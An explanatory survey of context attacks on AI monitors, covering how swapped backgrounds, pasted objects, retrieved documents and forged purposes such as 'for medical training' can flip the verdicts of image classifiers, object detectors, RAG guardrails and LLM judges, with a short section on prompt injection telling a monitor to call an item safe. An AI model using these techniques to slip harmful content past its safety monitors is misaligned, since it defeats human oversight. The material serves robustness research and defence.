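# Misleading AI monitors by changing the surroundings of what they judge

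## What a context attack on a monitor is

A monitor is a classifier or model that inspects content or behaviour and flags what is dangerous or forbidden. Examples include email filters and programs that block harmful messages sent to a chatbot. Most monitors receive more than the item they judge. A camera system receives the street along with the pedestrian, and a comment filter may receive the whole thread along with the newest comment. A context attack tries to change the monitor's verdict by altering these surroundings while leaving the item itself unchanged. The idea is older than modern AI. By 2004, spammers were padding their emails with innocuous words to get the sales pitch past simple filters.

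In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted cut-outs of objects from photographs onto the backgrounds of other photographs, ranging from scenes that suit the object to scenes that clash with it. Across 35 vision models, accuracy at naming the object was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the worst-matched backgrounds than on the best-matched. The drop persisted after they corrected for the particular object, the particular background, and the object's size and position. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) reported that a commercial tagging service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but did not include the word among its top five labels for cows by the sea. Those were different photographs, so pose and light may also have played a part, a problem that pasting cut-outs mostly avoids.

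In text, for example, the reply "Great argument!" is praise under a careful post. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, found it on a Wikipedia discussion page under a comment that told someone they were "inherently stupid". They list it among the replies that are hard to label as toxic or harmless without the previous comment. They had one group of crowd workers label 250 comments alone and another group label the same comments with the previous comment and the discussion title. With this context, nine comments became toxic and four stopped being toxic, a change in 13 of the 250 labels (5.2%). Some of those changes may be ordinary disagreement between the two groups.

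### Target, context and the robustness requirement

The target, *t*, is the object, message or action that the monitor has to judge. The context, *c*, is everything else the monitor receives with it, such as a background, other objects in the picture, documents or earlier messages. The monitor is a function *f*(*t*, *c*) that returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". In a context attack, the attacker keeps every pixel or character of *t* the same and replaces *c* with some *c*′, hoping that *f*(*t*, *c*′) will differ from *f*(*t*, *c*). Most attackers want a false negative, in which the monitor passes a harmful target as harmless.

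Suppose that the true label depends on *t* alone. Then a change of context gives the monitor no good reason to change its verdict, and it should satisfy

*f*(*t*, *c*) = *f*(*t*, *c*′) for every *c* and *c*′.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) states this robustness requirement for guardrails, which are separate models that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. An input guardrail labels the user's query, and an output guardrail labels the model's response after reading it with the query. Their context comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and adds them to the query before the language model answers. Adding encyclopaedia passages to a harmful query does not make it less harmful, so its label should not change, but in the paper's tests it sometimes did.

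They call each changed verdict a flip. The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when only the context changes. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answers. But a low flip rate doesn't show that a monitor is accurate, since one that passes everything has a flip rate of zero. So they also distinguish negative flips, in which a correct verdict becomes a wrong one.

The requirement is a special case of a condition that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) defined for predictors in general in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let *Z* be something that should not influence the prediction, and let *X*(*z*) be the input as it would have been had *Z* taken the value *z*. Counterfactual invariance to *Z* means that the predictor's output for *X*(*z*) stays the same whatever value *z* takes. For instance, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian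 food" should not change a program's conclusion about the reviewer's mood. Ordinary data never include the counterfactual version of an input, so Veitch and colleagues could derive only indirect signs of invariance from them. The tester of a monitor can often build both versions by keeping the target and replacing the rest.

### Irrelevant context and forgeable context

Everything above assumes that the true label depends on *t* alone. For example, a cow is still a cow when it is photographed on a beach. Such context is irrelevant to the label, although it can still predict the label well. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to appear with praise and sushi with complaints. Swapping the dish in a review would not change whether the writer was pleased, but a model trained on those reviews can reduce its error by treating "pizza"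 as a sign of praise.

Other context is part of what the monitor has to judge. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) gives an example with two pictures of a lifting sling and two requests. In one picture the sling is visibly damaged. If the user wants to lift something with it, the right response is a warning, but if the user wants to use it in a lesson with no load, the right response is to allow the request. With the other picture, neither request is risky. A rule that looks only at the picture or only at the request therefore can't be right in all four cases.

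A monitor that met the robustness requirement here would be wrong by design. The same is true when content rules depend on why somebody shows an image. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests vision-language models, which process images and text together, on cases where a medical, educational or public-safety purpose affects whether content complies. Several open models did very well when the context named no purpose or concerned children, but much worse when it named one of those three purposes, because they gave the context too little weight.

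But anyone can type "for medical training". An attacker can often forge relevant context, so the designer has to decide how far to believe it, which the equation above does not address. Nor can an analyst tell from the data alone whether context is relevant. Veitch and colleagues treat that as a judgement the analyst must make for each use. For example, a kitchen behind a knife is irrelevant to a monitor that looks for knives, but it is evidence for one that looks for threats, and an attacker who can choose where to stand can supply that evidence.

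Even people are unsure how context should affect their judgment of messages in a conversation. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports that raters changed their label for 12% of the tweets once they saw the context. The researchers reviewed those 1,070 changes and attributed some to context that was truly needed and others to the tone of the surrounding messages misleading raters. They judged the label arbitrary in 14% of the cases. Studies also differ on whether context makes comments seem more or less toxic. Raters in the study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues mostly found comments more toxic in context. In the 10,000 posts studied in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), the previous post usually made no difference, but when it did, it mostly lowered the perceived toxicity.

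### Why using context is normally right

Showing a monitor only the target would easily make it immune to context attacks, but would also make it less accurate. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain black, white or noise backgrounds, models' accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs. When they removed the object and filled in the hole, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, from about a thousand categories. Surroundings carry information about what is in them, which helps a model identify something small, dark or half hidden.

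Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) argue in *ORIC* that the rest of a scene dominates a model's judgment about an object whenever the region containing the object gives weak evidence. In a picture of an office, GPT-5 found the computer mouse and missed a prominent train. Li and colleagues also put fifty questions to four models, first about objects whose presence or absence suited the scene and then, for the same pictures, about objects whose presence or absence did not. F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, fell from between 96 and 100 to about 60. Context may not explain the whole drop, because some of the new objects may have been harder to see. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) likewise reports that scenes help models identify objects that belong there and distract them from objects that do not.

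Bayes' rule shows how much weight a context deserves. Suppose that the target alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that an item is harmful, a probability of 80%. The monitor then sees a context that comes with 40% of harmless items and 5% of harmful ones. To update, it multiplies the odds by the ratio of those rates:

4 × (0.05 / 0.40) = 0.5,

which is odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. A monitor that flags whatever is more likely harmful than not will pass the item. As long as nobody tampers with the context this is the right policy, because two in three such items are harmless.

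Now let attackers attach that context to half of all harmful items. All of that half carries it, and the other half carries it at the old rate of 5%, so the rate among harmful items rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The correct odds become

4 × (0.525 / 0.40) = 5.25,

or 5.25 to 1, a probability of 84%. The context that used to speak for the item now speaks slightly against it. A monitor that still relies on the old rates will go on answering 33% and passing the items. Far less forgery is enough to spoil the policy, as the same sum shows for other amounts:

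| Share of harmful items that get the forged context | Rate of that context among harmful items | Correct odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 1 in 19 | 10% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 in 19 | 40% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| half | 52.5% | 5.25 to 1 | 84% |

If attackers forge the context for more than one in nineteen harmful items, passing the item is the wrong decision. If they forge it for seven in nineteen, the context carries no information, and the monitor would do just as well ignoring it.

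Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the evidence from the target and the evidence from the context are independent given the label. Among harmful items, how suspicious the target looks must be unrelated to which context comes with it, and the same must hold among harmless items. Real attackers may well break this assumption, because they have most to gain from adding a reassuring context to items that already look borderline. The forged share would then be higher than average for those items.

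*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyzes a simple linear model with robust features, whose relation to the label stays fixed, and spurious features, whose relation to the label can change after training. A model that sees only the original training examples cannot tell the two apart, because both predict the label there. A monitor trained only on such examples would have the same problem, and an attacker could change the spurious relation at a time of their choosing.

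### What the attacker knows and can write

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data and the model's architecture, and can calculate which change to the context will move the verdict furthest. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals. Some black-box attackers can still submit inputs and read the answers, so they can try one context after another until the monitor passes the target. Others cannot query the monitor, so they have to guess, or prepare a context against their own model and hope it also works on the monitor. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. NIST regards white-box tests as a check against the worst case and black-box attacks as the most practical.

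Knowledge alone does not help an attacker who cannot change the input. NIST calls the ability to alter a trained model's input "testing data control", and a context attack depends on which parts of the input that control covers. Someone who uploads an edited picture can change the entire background, while someone who walks past a camera can only bring things into the scene. The author of a message usually also wrote some of the earlier ones. With a RAG system, an outsider may be able to publish a page that the system later retrieves, but normally cannot write the records that the operator's software adds. In the odds example, the forged share depends on which context attackers can write, and context that they cannot write keeps its old rates.

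### Neighbouring attacks

Most research on misleading classifiers concerns changes to the target. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model gets it wrong even though it still resembles the original. For images, the standard alteration is a faint disturbance spread over every pixel, object and background alike. For language models, it can be as small as one word. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, report that Anthropic's Claude Haiku labels the friendly reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaces "you". This is not a context attack because the edit, however harmless, changes the target.

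An adversarial patch is a small image region that an attacker computes to make a vision model err. It can be as visible as the attacker likes. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, point out that this makes patches more practical than faint disturbances, because an attacker can print one and put it on a wall or a bumper. A printed pattern that fools a model through a camera is called a physical adversarial example. A patch is part of the context unless it is stuck over the target, such as a stop sign.

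A patch away from the object can work because some object detectors can use the whole image when judging each object. Detectors draw boxes around the objects in an image and name them. Researchers usually score them by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and averages accuracy over the object categories. Some older detectors, such as R-CNN, examined each candidate region separately, so the surroundings could not affect the result, but they were slow and less accurate. Faster designs such as YOLO process the whole image in one pass, and each box can draw on all of it. Saha and colleagues call this use of context a "double-edged sword". They hid objects from YOLO with a patch in the corner of the picture.

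Monitors that are language models also face indirect prompt injection, which is easy to confuse with a context attack. NIST uses this term for attacks through instructions in outside material. For example, a document or message might order the monitor to report an item as safe. The attack succeeds when the model obeys text it should only have read. A context attack changes only the information the monitor uses to judge the item and gives no orders, so a defence that strips out commands would not stop it. A single document can combine both attacks.

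The monitors most open to this mixture are LLM judges, language models that grade or classify text, for example as safe or unsafe. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) divide the judge's task into two stages: interpreting a request's subject and severity, then applying a safety policy to that interpretation. Context affects the first stage. If a request contains unfamiliar slang, a one-line definition can turn it from unintelligible to plainly unsafe. The researchers tested 13 judges on requests built around terms and events from after July 2024. Correct explanations raised the average F1 by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and explanations that belonged to other requests caused no notable drop. The researchers describe the process as an implicit Bayesian update, in which context has the most effect where the judge had the least prior information.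 The judges that changed their verdicts most often with helpful context also tended to do so with irrelevant context, and the researchers warn that a more adaptable judge is more exposed to wrong information.

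## Photographs with a swapped background

The simplest context attack on an image classifier keeps the object and replaces the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a set of test images to measure how often this changes the classifier's answer. Their images come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and compare image classifiers.

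### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting set, ImageNet-9, has 450 test photographs per class. ImageNet supplies a box around each object, and a segmentation program traced the object's outline inside the box. The researchers could then cut out the object, cover the object in another photograph with strips of that photograph's background, and paste the cutout onto the result.

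In the version called Mixed-Same, the new background comes from the same class, so a dog stands where another dog used to be. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a class drawn at random. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Both versions contain pasted objects, so any harm from the pasting itself should lower both accuracies and drop out of the difference.

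Models trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 percentage points. Models trained only on the ImageNet photographs of the nine classes had gaps of 13 to 22 points. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, the gap was 6.0 points with the full training set and 14.3 with the nine-class set. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the gaps differed. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs of the same classes made no noticeable difference.

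Backgrounds can mislead a model because they usually help it classify photographs. Xiao and colleagues trained models on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, and these models classified 40% to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

An attacker can choose the background instead of drawing it at random. Xiao and colleagues searched their pool of backgrounds for ones that made the model name the background's class instead of the object's. For example, the model counts as fooled if it answers "insect" when shown a fish on a background from an insect photograph. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background in the pool fooled the model.

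The 87.5% figure is based on the worst background for each object, and a typical background does much less harm. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes still correctly named 75.6% of the objects on random backgrounds. A worst-case figure also rises with the number of backgrounds tried. If each background had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the model, an attacker who tried 2,000 of them would succeed about 86% of the time. The 87.5% therefore mostly reflects what an attacker who can query the model repeatedly could achieve.

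Some backgrounds, however, caused errors on many objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects. An attacker who found such a background could reuse it instead of searching for a new one for each object. For a monitor that looks for weapons, a comparable background would be one reusable scene that makes it miss half of all weapons, but ImageNet-9 has no weapon class on which to test this.

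Xiao and colleagues also counted the photographs that a model classified correctly as a whole but got wrong when the object was placed on a random background. These negative flips made up about 35% of the test set for a model trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs, and the researchers concluded that the model needed the background to classify them. That conclusion probably overstates the role of the background. The same model scored 86.0% on the original photographs, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so it lost about 12 of the 32 points even when the new background came from the same class.

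### Training on random backgrounds

One remedy is to break the link between object and background in the training data. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on Mixed-Rand images, in which the background is unrelated to the label. It was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than the model trained on ordinary photographs. When it received only a background, its accuracy fell to about 15%, close to chance. But on ordinary photographs it scored 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for the model trained on them.

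Most of this loss seems to come from training on crude cut-outs rather than from ignoring useful context. In the same paper, a model trained on Mixed-Same images, which could still learn from the background, scored only 75.0% on ordinary photographs.

Later work supports that reading. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, removed the objects from their photographs with an image-generation model that fills in the missing scenery. They then pasted each object onto varied backgrounds at varied sizes and positions, and mixed these images with ordinary photographs during training. They added the parts of the method one at a time for a small vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches:

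| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 79.1% |
| Objects pasted onto other photographs | 31.6% |
| + varied object sizes | 43.0% |
| + backgrounds with their own object removed | 68.7% |
| + ordinary photographs mixed in | 81.2% |
| Complete method | 81.4% |

The complete method beat ordinary training by up to 6 points, depending on the model, and it reduced but did not eliminate the drop on unusual backgrounds in three tests, including ImageNet-9. For two models that already had a strong training recipe, accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed about the same. So a developer can make a classifier less dependent on backgrounds without giving up accuracy, at least on ImageNet.

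### Backgrounds at graded distances

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand offer only two degrees of mismatch. To cover more degrees, Bersch and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-OOC1k. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery, and collected 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they combined cut-outs with 260 of the backgrounds to make 953,862 images.

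They took their measure of distance from image classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds one vector of weights for each class, and classes that look alike tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. For classes *i* and *j* with vectors *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ, the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*ⱼ‖).

Bersch and colleagues put these distances on a common scale and averaged them over ten classifiers. For each background, they then ranked the classes by distance from the original object. If the photograph once showed a hen, other birds come first.

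Across 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 farthest ranks than for the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points. The decline was gradual, with each additional 100 ranks reducing the odds of a correct answer by about 4%. Any mismatch between subject and scene therefore helps an attacker, and a larger mismatch helps more.

The distances come from classifiers, which could make the result circular, but 21 models from families that had not contributed to the scale still lost 13.3 points on average. Rebuilding the scale from three other models gave an average fall of 12.0 points. Scales based on language or on a taxonomy of words gave different curves, which fell and then rose. A person's sense of which scenes are odd may therefore be a poor guide to which scenes will mislead a classifier.

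The effect also varied widely between scenes. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance, so less related objects were easier to recognise. Nature scenes mostly hindered recognition, while rooms, roads and other human surroundings more often helped. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes may create narrower expectations about what belongs in them, but they did not test this.

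Models can sometimes name a missing object from the background alone. When they were wrong, about a quarter of their answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object, compared with about 3% expected by chance. A background therefore often pushes the model towards a particular family of classes, and an attacker can choose which one.

### Found-but-lost errors

A wrong answer on a swapped background might mean that the model never detected the object. Bersch and colleagues tested this in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into 196 patches and processes them in twelve blocks, where the patches exchange information. A separate summary token collects information from all the patches, and the model computes its answer from this token. At each block, the researchers applied the model's final classification step to each patch separately to find which class the patch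 supported.

In the clearest correct answers, the number of patches that supported the object's class grew from about 2 to 142. In other cases the process went wrong in the following way:

1. Some patches came to support the object's class, but their number stopped growing at about 54.
2. Up to the second-to-last block, the summary token also moved towards the object's class.
3. In the last block, the patches' support for the object kept growing while the summary token moved away from it. Its closeness to the correct class, on a scale from 0% to 100%, fell from about 48% to 23%.
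4. The model gave a wrong answer, usually with the correct class in second place.

Bersch and colleagues call an error "found but lost" if at least 20 patches support the correct class at the end. In 98.7% of these errors, the correct class was among the model's top five predictions.

ViT-B/16 classified 57.2% of the 75,000 images in this analysis correctly, and 14.1% were found-but-lost errors. In the remaining 28.7%, few or no patches supported the correct class. These detection failures also account for most of the drop in accuracy with distance, since the share of found-but-lost errors changed only modestly. Fixing the summary step would therefore remove many errors but leave most of the effect of context.

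The researchers tested a rule for recovering the lost answers. In found-but-lost errors, the patches that support the correct class often form a compact cluster, while those for the wrong class are scattered. The rule swaps the first and second answers if the second answer's patches are more tightly clustered, the two scores are close, and the two classes are not near neighbours. It corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and broke 456 correct answers. It also happened to correct 428 other errors, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

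Bersch and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 75,000 images, however, so the gain on new images could be smaller. With the same thresholds, four other vision transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points, and in one of them the rule spoiled more correct answers than it fixed found-but-lost errors. The researchers did not examine other kinds of network in this way or show what causes the summary to go wrong. They present the rule as a diagnostic tool and do not recommend using it in practice.

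### How people use scenes

People also find objects harder to recognise in the wrong place. *The influence of scene context on object recognition* (Munneke, Brentari and Peelen, 2013) reports an experiment in which twelve volunteers saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and then named the object in the foreground. They named 77.4% of the objects in scenes that suited them, such as a priest in a church, and 56.0% in scenes that did not, such as a priest on a football field. Colour could explain some of this difference, because the priest's robes matched the church wall. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with greyscale pictures and pairs of similarly shaped objects, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp. Accuracy was 63.0% in suitable scenes and 49.7% in unsuitable ones.

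The scene matters more when the object is harder to see. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) compared how well people recognized an object alone and in the full photograph. Showing the full photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest. This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, since context should count most when the object itself provides weak evidence. People did worse with objects moved into photographs of a different class than with objects shown alone.

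Scenes can affect how people perceive the details of an object. In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, Markov and Võ (2025) asked people to report details such as how far open a laptop had been. Unsuitable scenes made the reports slightly less precise, but suitable scenes were no better than a control picture that blended two scenes. The type of scene explained only about 0.2% of the variation in errors.

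Models may depend on backgrounds more than people do. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016) compared volunteers with AlexNet, an early deep network, on 127 classes. The volunteers did better when only the object was visible (81.3% correct against 75.3%), but AlexNet did better when only the background was visible (41.7% against 18.4%). However, the researchers had trained a separate copy of AlexNet on backgrounds alone, and the volunteers had no such practice. The comparison shows that backgrounds contain information people do not normally use, but not that an ordinary classifier relies on it.

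The 13 to 21 points that Munneke's volunteers lost are also not comparable to the 9 to 19 points that the models lost, because the volunteers had less than a tenth of a second to look. A human moderator reviewing a flagged image has much longer, and Xiao and colleagues note that people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs.

### Whether cutting and pasting explains the errors

Most of these experiments used pasted objects, which can have rough edges, the wrong size or the wrong lighting. Models may therefore fail because the picture looks damaged. Xiao and colleagues control for this by comparing Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same, where the objects are also pasted. This works if pasting does equal harm in both sets, but a dog might blend in better with a background taken from another dog photo.

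Bersch and colleagues checked more directly by measuring 18 properties of their images, such as the position, size and outline of the object. None varied much with distance, and the largest correlation was 0.027. When they adjusted for position, size and the average difficulty of each background and cut-out, the mean fall shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points, but all 35 models still showed a decline. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, adjusting for jumps in brightness and colour at the object's edge made almost no further difference. They could not fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a purely visual mismatch between a particular object and a particular scene.

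In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) tested models on CounterAnimal, a set of unedited photographs of animals against common and rare backgrounds. ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, scored 87.3% on the common backgrounds and 71.6% on the rare ones. SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text, fell from 92.0% to 82.4%. The animals themselves also differ between the two groups. Cropping the photographs to the animal reduced ConvNeXt's drop only from 15.6 to 11.5 points. The remaining drop may come from scenery left inside the crop or from the animals' pose and visibility.

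### Using context without depending on it

Cropping removes misleading scenery and useful scenery alike. Janouskova and colleagues propose a way to keep the useful part. A detector first proposes regions that might contain an object of any kind, each with a score *w* for how much it looks like one. The classifier then labels every cropped region and, separately, the whole image. Among the crops, the method picks the one with the highest product of *w* and the classifier's confidence *p*. It uses that crop's label if

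*w*(crop) × *p*(crop) > *w*(max) × *p*(whole image),

where *w*(max) is the highest object score in the image. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole image.

| Model and test | Whole image | Crop only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| ConvNeXt, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| SigLIP2, ordinary ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
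| SigLIP2, rare backgrounds | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |

The combination matched or beat both alternatives in all four comparisons, without retraining. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come simply from combining two predictions. The method also depends on finding the right object. On a set of photographs where that was difficult, it did not improve ConvNeXt's score and lowered SigLIP2's by 1.3 points.

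A monitor faces a harder test when the background makes the whole-image prediction confidently wrong. Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures, comes close to this because each breed appears with one kind of background in training and another in testing. ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on whole images and, after additional training on crops, 94.3% on crops alone. The combination scored 83.0%, 11 points lower than crops alone, because the rule favors the more confident prediction even when the confidence comes from the background. An attacker who can choose the background would aim for those cases. Against such attackers, a monitor may do better with the crop alone, although that would lower SigLIP2's score on ordinary photographs by about 5 points.

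## An elephant pasted into a living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) showed in *The Elephant in the Room* that a strange object in one corner of a picture can affect the boxes an object detector draws elsewhere, though it should not. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a photograph of a living room, and ran a detector with the elephant in many different positions. At several positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book at some positions, and relabelled a chair as a couch.

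These are two kinds of context effect. The cup goes undetected when the elephant is added to its surroundings, and the elephant goes undetected when only its own position in the room changes. An attacker could use either effect, by adding another object to the scene or by choosing where to place the target.

### Moving one object across a photograph

The photographs came from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with outlines around objects from 80 categories. Rosenfeld and colleagues picked random pairs of photographs and copied a random object from one into the other. They moved it across the picture in steps of 10 pixels, which gave about a thousand test images per pair. They changed no pixels except those under the pasted object.

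Unlike an attacker with an adversarial patch, the researchers optimised nothing. They tried ordinary pictures, such as a bear or a keyboard, in one position after another. Their printed examples are the most striking ones, however, because they ranked the results by how many new kinds of object the detector reported.

The effect extended beyond detectors. In a preliminary trial with Google's image-analysis service, moving a pasted keyboard changed the service's reading of a distant sign from "dog bi" to "La Cop".

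### How often other objects changed

To measure how common such changes are, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved objects across 29 photographs in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they paired the new boxes with the original ones, allowing a pair only if both boxes had the same label. Each pair received an overlap score between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (identical boxes). The score for the whole picture was

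*S* = (sum of the overlap scores) / max(*n*′ − 1, *n*),

where *n* is the number of boxes in the original picture and *n*′ the number in the altered one. The subtraction allows for the box around the pasted object. A position counted as affected if *S* fell below a threshold.

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
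| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers nothing | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9.0% | 22.4% |

Where the pasted object covered nothing, the detections changed at 4.5% of positions with a threshold of 0.5 and at 22.4% with a threshold of 0.99. The stricter threshold counts tiny shifts as changes. If a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by one pixel, its overlap with the old box is 99/101, or about 0.98, which is below 0.99. The box would have to move by more than a third of its width for the overlap to fall below 0.5. But the looser threshold can miss a lost object. In a picture with five boxes, losing one lowers *S* only to 0.8, and *S* falls below 0.5 only when three are lost.

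A monitor that looks for knives needs a correctly labelled box around the knife, and a shift of one pixel doesn't matter. For this purpose 22.4% is much too high, while 4.5% may be too low because it leaves out the loss of a single object in a crowded picture. The 9.0% at a threshold of 0.95 is a reasonable upper limit, since losing or relabelling any object in a picture with fewer than twenty boxes brings *S* below 0.95. The caption to the results describes a different rule, in which the threshold applies to each pair of boxes. Under that rule a lost object would count at every threshold, and the upper limit would be 2.4%.

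Even a rate of 4.5% could help an attacker who can query the monitor. If the bad positions were equally common in every picture, an attacker trying positions at random would need about 22 attempts on average to change something. Hiding one particular object would usually take longer, because the change may affect another object instead.

### How distant content reaches a box

Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed several possible causes but did not establish any of them. One is that a detector's features have large receptive fields, where a feature's receptive field is the part of the picture that can influence it. The detector passes the picture through many layers of small filters, and a filter three cells wide extends the receptive field by two cells. If earlier layers have halved the picture's resolution five times, each cell step spans 32 pixels, so one such filter adds 64 pixels to the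 field's width.

*LiM-YOLO* (2025), which adapts a YOLO detector to find ships, estimates that the effective receptive fields of two of the detector's output stages are about 673 and 934 pixels across, both wider than a typical COCO photograph. But *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), on networks that reconstruct medical images, notes that a pixel's influence falls with distance, roughly along a bell curve. This fits a result from *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019), in which inserted objects were likely to cause errors when close to existing ones.

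Surroundings can also affect detection because many detectors collect an object's features from a rectangle. Few objects are rectangular, so the rectangle also includes background and parts of other things. A step called pooling divides the rectangle into smaller windows and keeps the strongest response in each, even if it comes from a neighbouring object. Even the features that lie on the object may be affected by content outside the rectangle, because their receptive fields are large.

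The last route is non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping boxes. Detectors often propose several boxes for one object, so this step keeps the box with the highest score, deletes others that overlap it too much, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that a pasted object could set off a chain reaction:

1. The pasted object partly covers object A, and A's box disappears.
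2. A box around object B, which A's box used to suppress, now survives.
3. B's box suppresses another box farther away, and so on.

This chain starts with a covered object, so it does not easily explain the changes at positions where nothing was covered. Surroundings can also affect detectors that don't use suppression. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors, including YOLO26, which has no suppression step. When they replaced the scenery behind single objects, YOLO26 missed about 2.6 times as many objects as in the original photographs.

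### A cat read as a zebra

Rosenfeld and colleagues think that feature interference, in which features from other content mix with those of the object, may be the root cause of most of these errors. They illustrate it with a picture in which the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. They removed parts of the picture and ran the detector again:

| What remained of the picture | Label |
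|---|---|
| Everything | Zebra |
| Only the contents of the box | Zebra |
| Only the cat | Cat |
| The cat, with random noise outside the box | Dog |

Blanking everything outside the box did not correct the label, but removing everything inside it except the cat did. So the pixels around the cat inside the box were enough to produce the wrong label. The noise outside the box then changed the label again.

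This is a single picture, and random noise is not ordinary scenery. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) later provided broader evidence in *Out-of-the-box*. They looked for small sets of pixels sufficient for a detection and found that about 62% of these sets extended beyond the detector's bounding box.

### Objections to the pasted elephant

Elephants are not normally found in living rooms, and pasted objects have abrupt edges. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that either could cause the detector's errors. To avoid unrealistic combinations, they also copied objects to new places within the same photograph, and the errors persisted. For example, the detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control. The copies still had unnatural edges, so this test did not rule out the edges as a cause.

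Zlotnikov and colleagues moved objects to new positions within the same photograph and filled the holes with generated scenery. They used only moves in which the object did not overlap any other labelled object. On average, the detectors missed the moved object 16.4% more often, with results ranging from no increase for YOLO26 to 40.7% for Faster R-CNN, an older design. Misses across all objects in the picture rose by between 1.9% and 8.2%, with a rise of 2.5% for YOLO26. Since YOLO26 missed the moved object no more often than before, its additional misses must have been among objects that nobody had moved or covered. Rosenfeld and colleagues reported this effect in 2018.

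In the experiments with replaced scenery, Zlotnikov and colleagues varied how smoothly they blended the object into the picture, from raw pasting to heavy smoothing. The size of the effect varied, but the pattern stayed the same. They then sorted 36,335 objects in unedited photographs by how often such objects occur in that type of scene. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the worst-matched fifth than in the middle fifth. They also did somewhat worse on the best-matched fifth than on the middle fifth, so a more typical scene is not always easier. These groups contain different objects, and differences in size or visibility may explain some of the gap.

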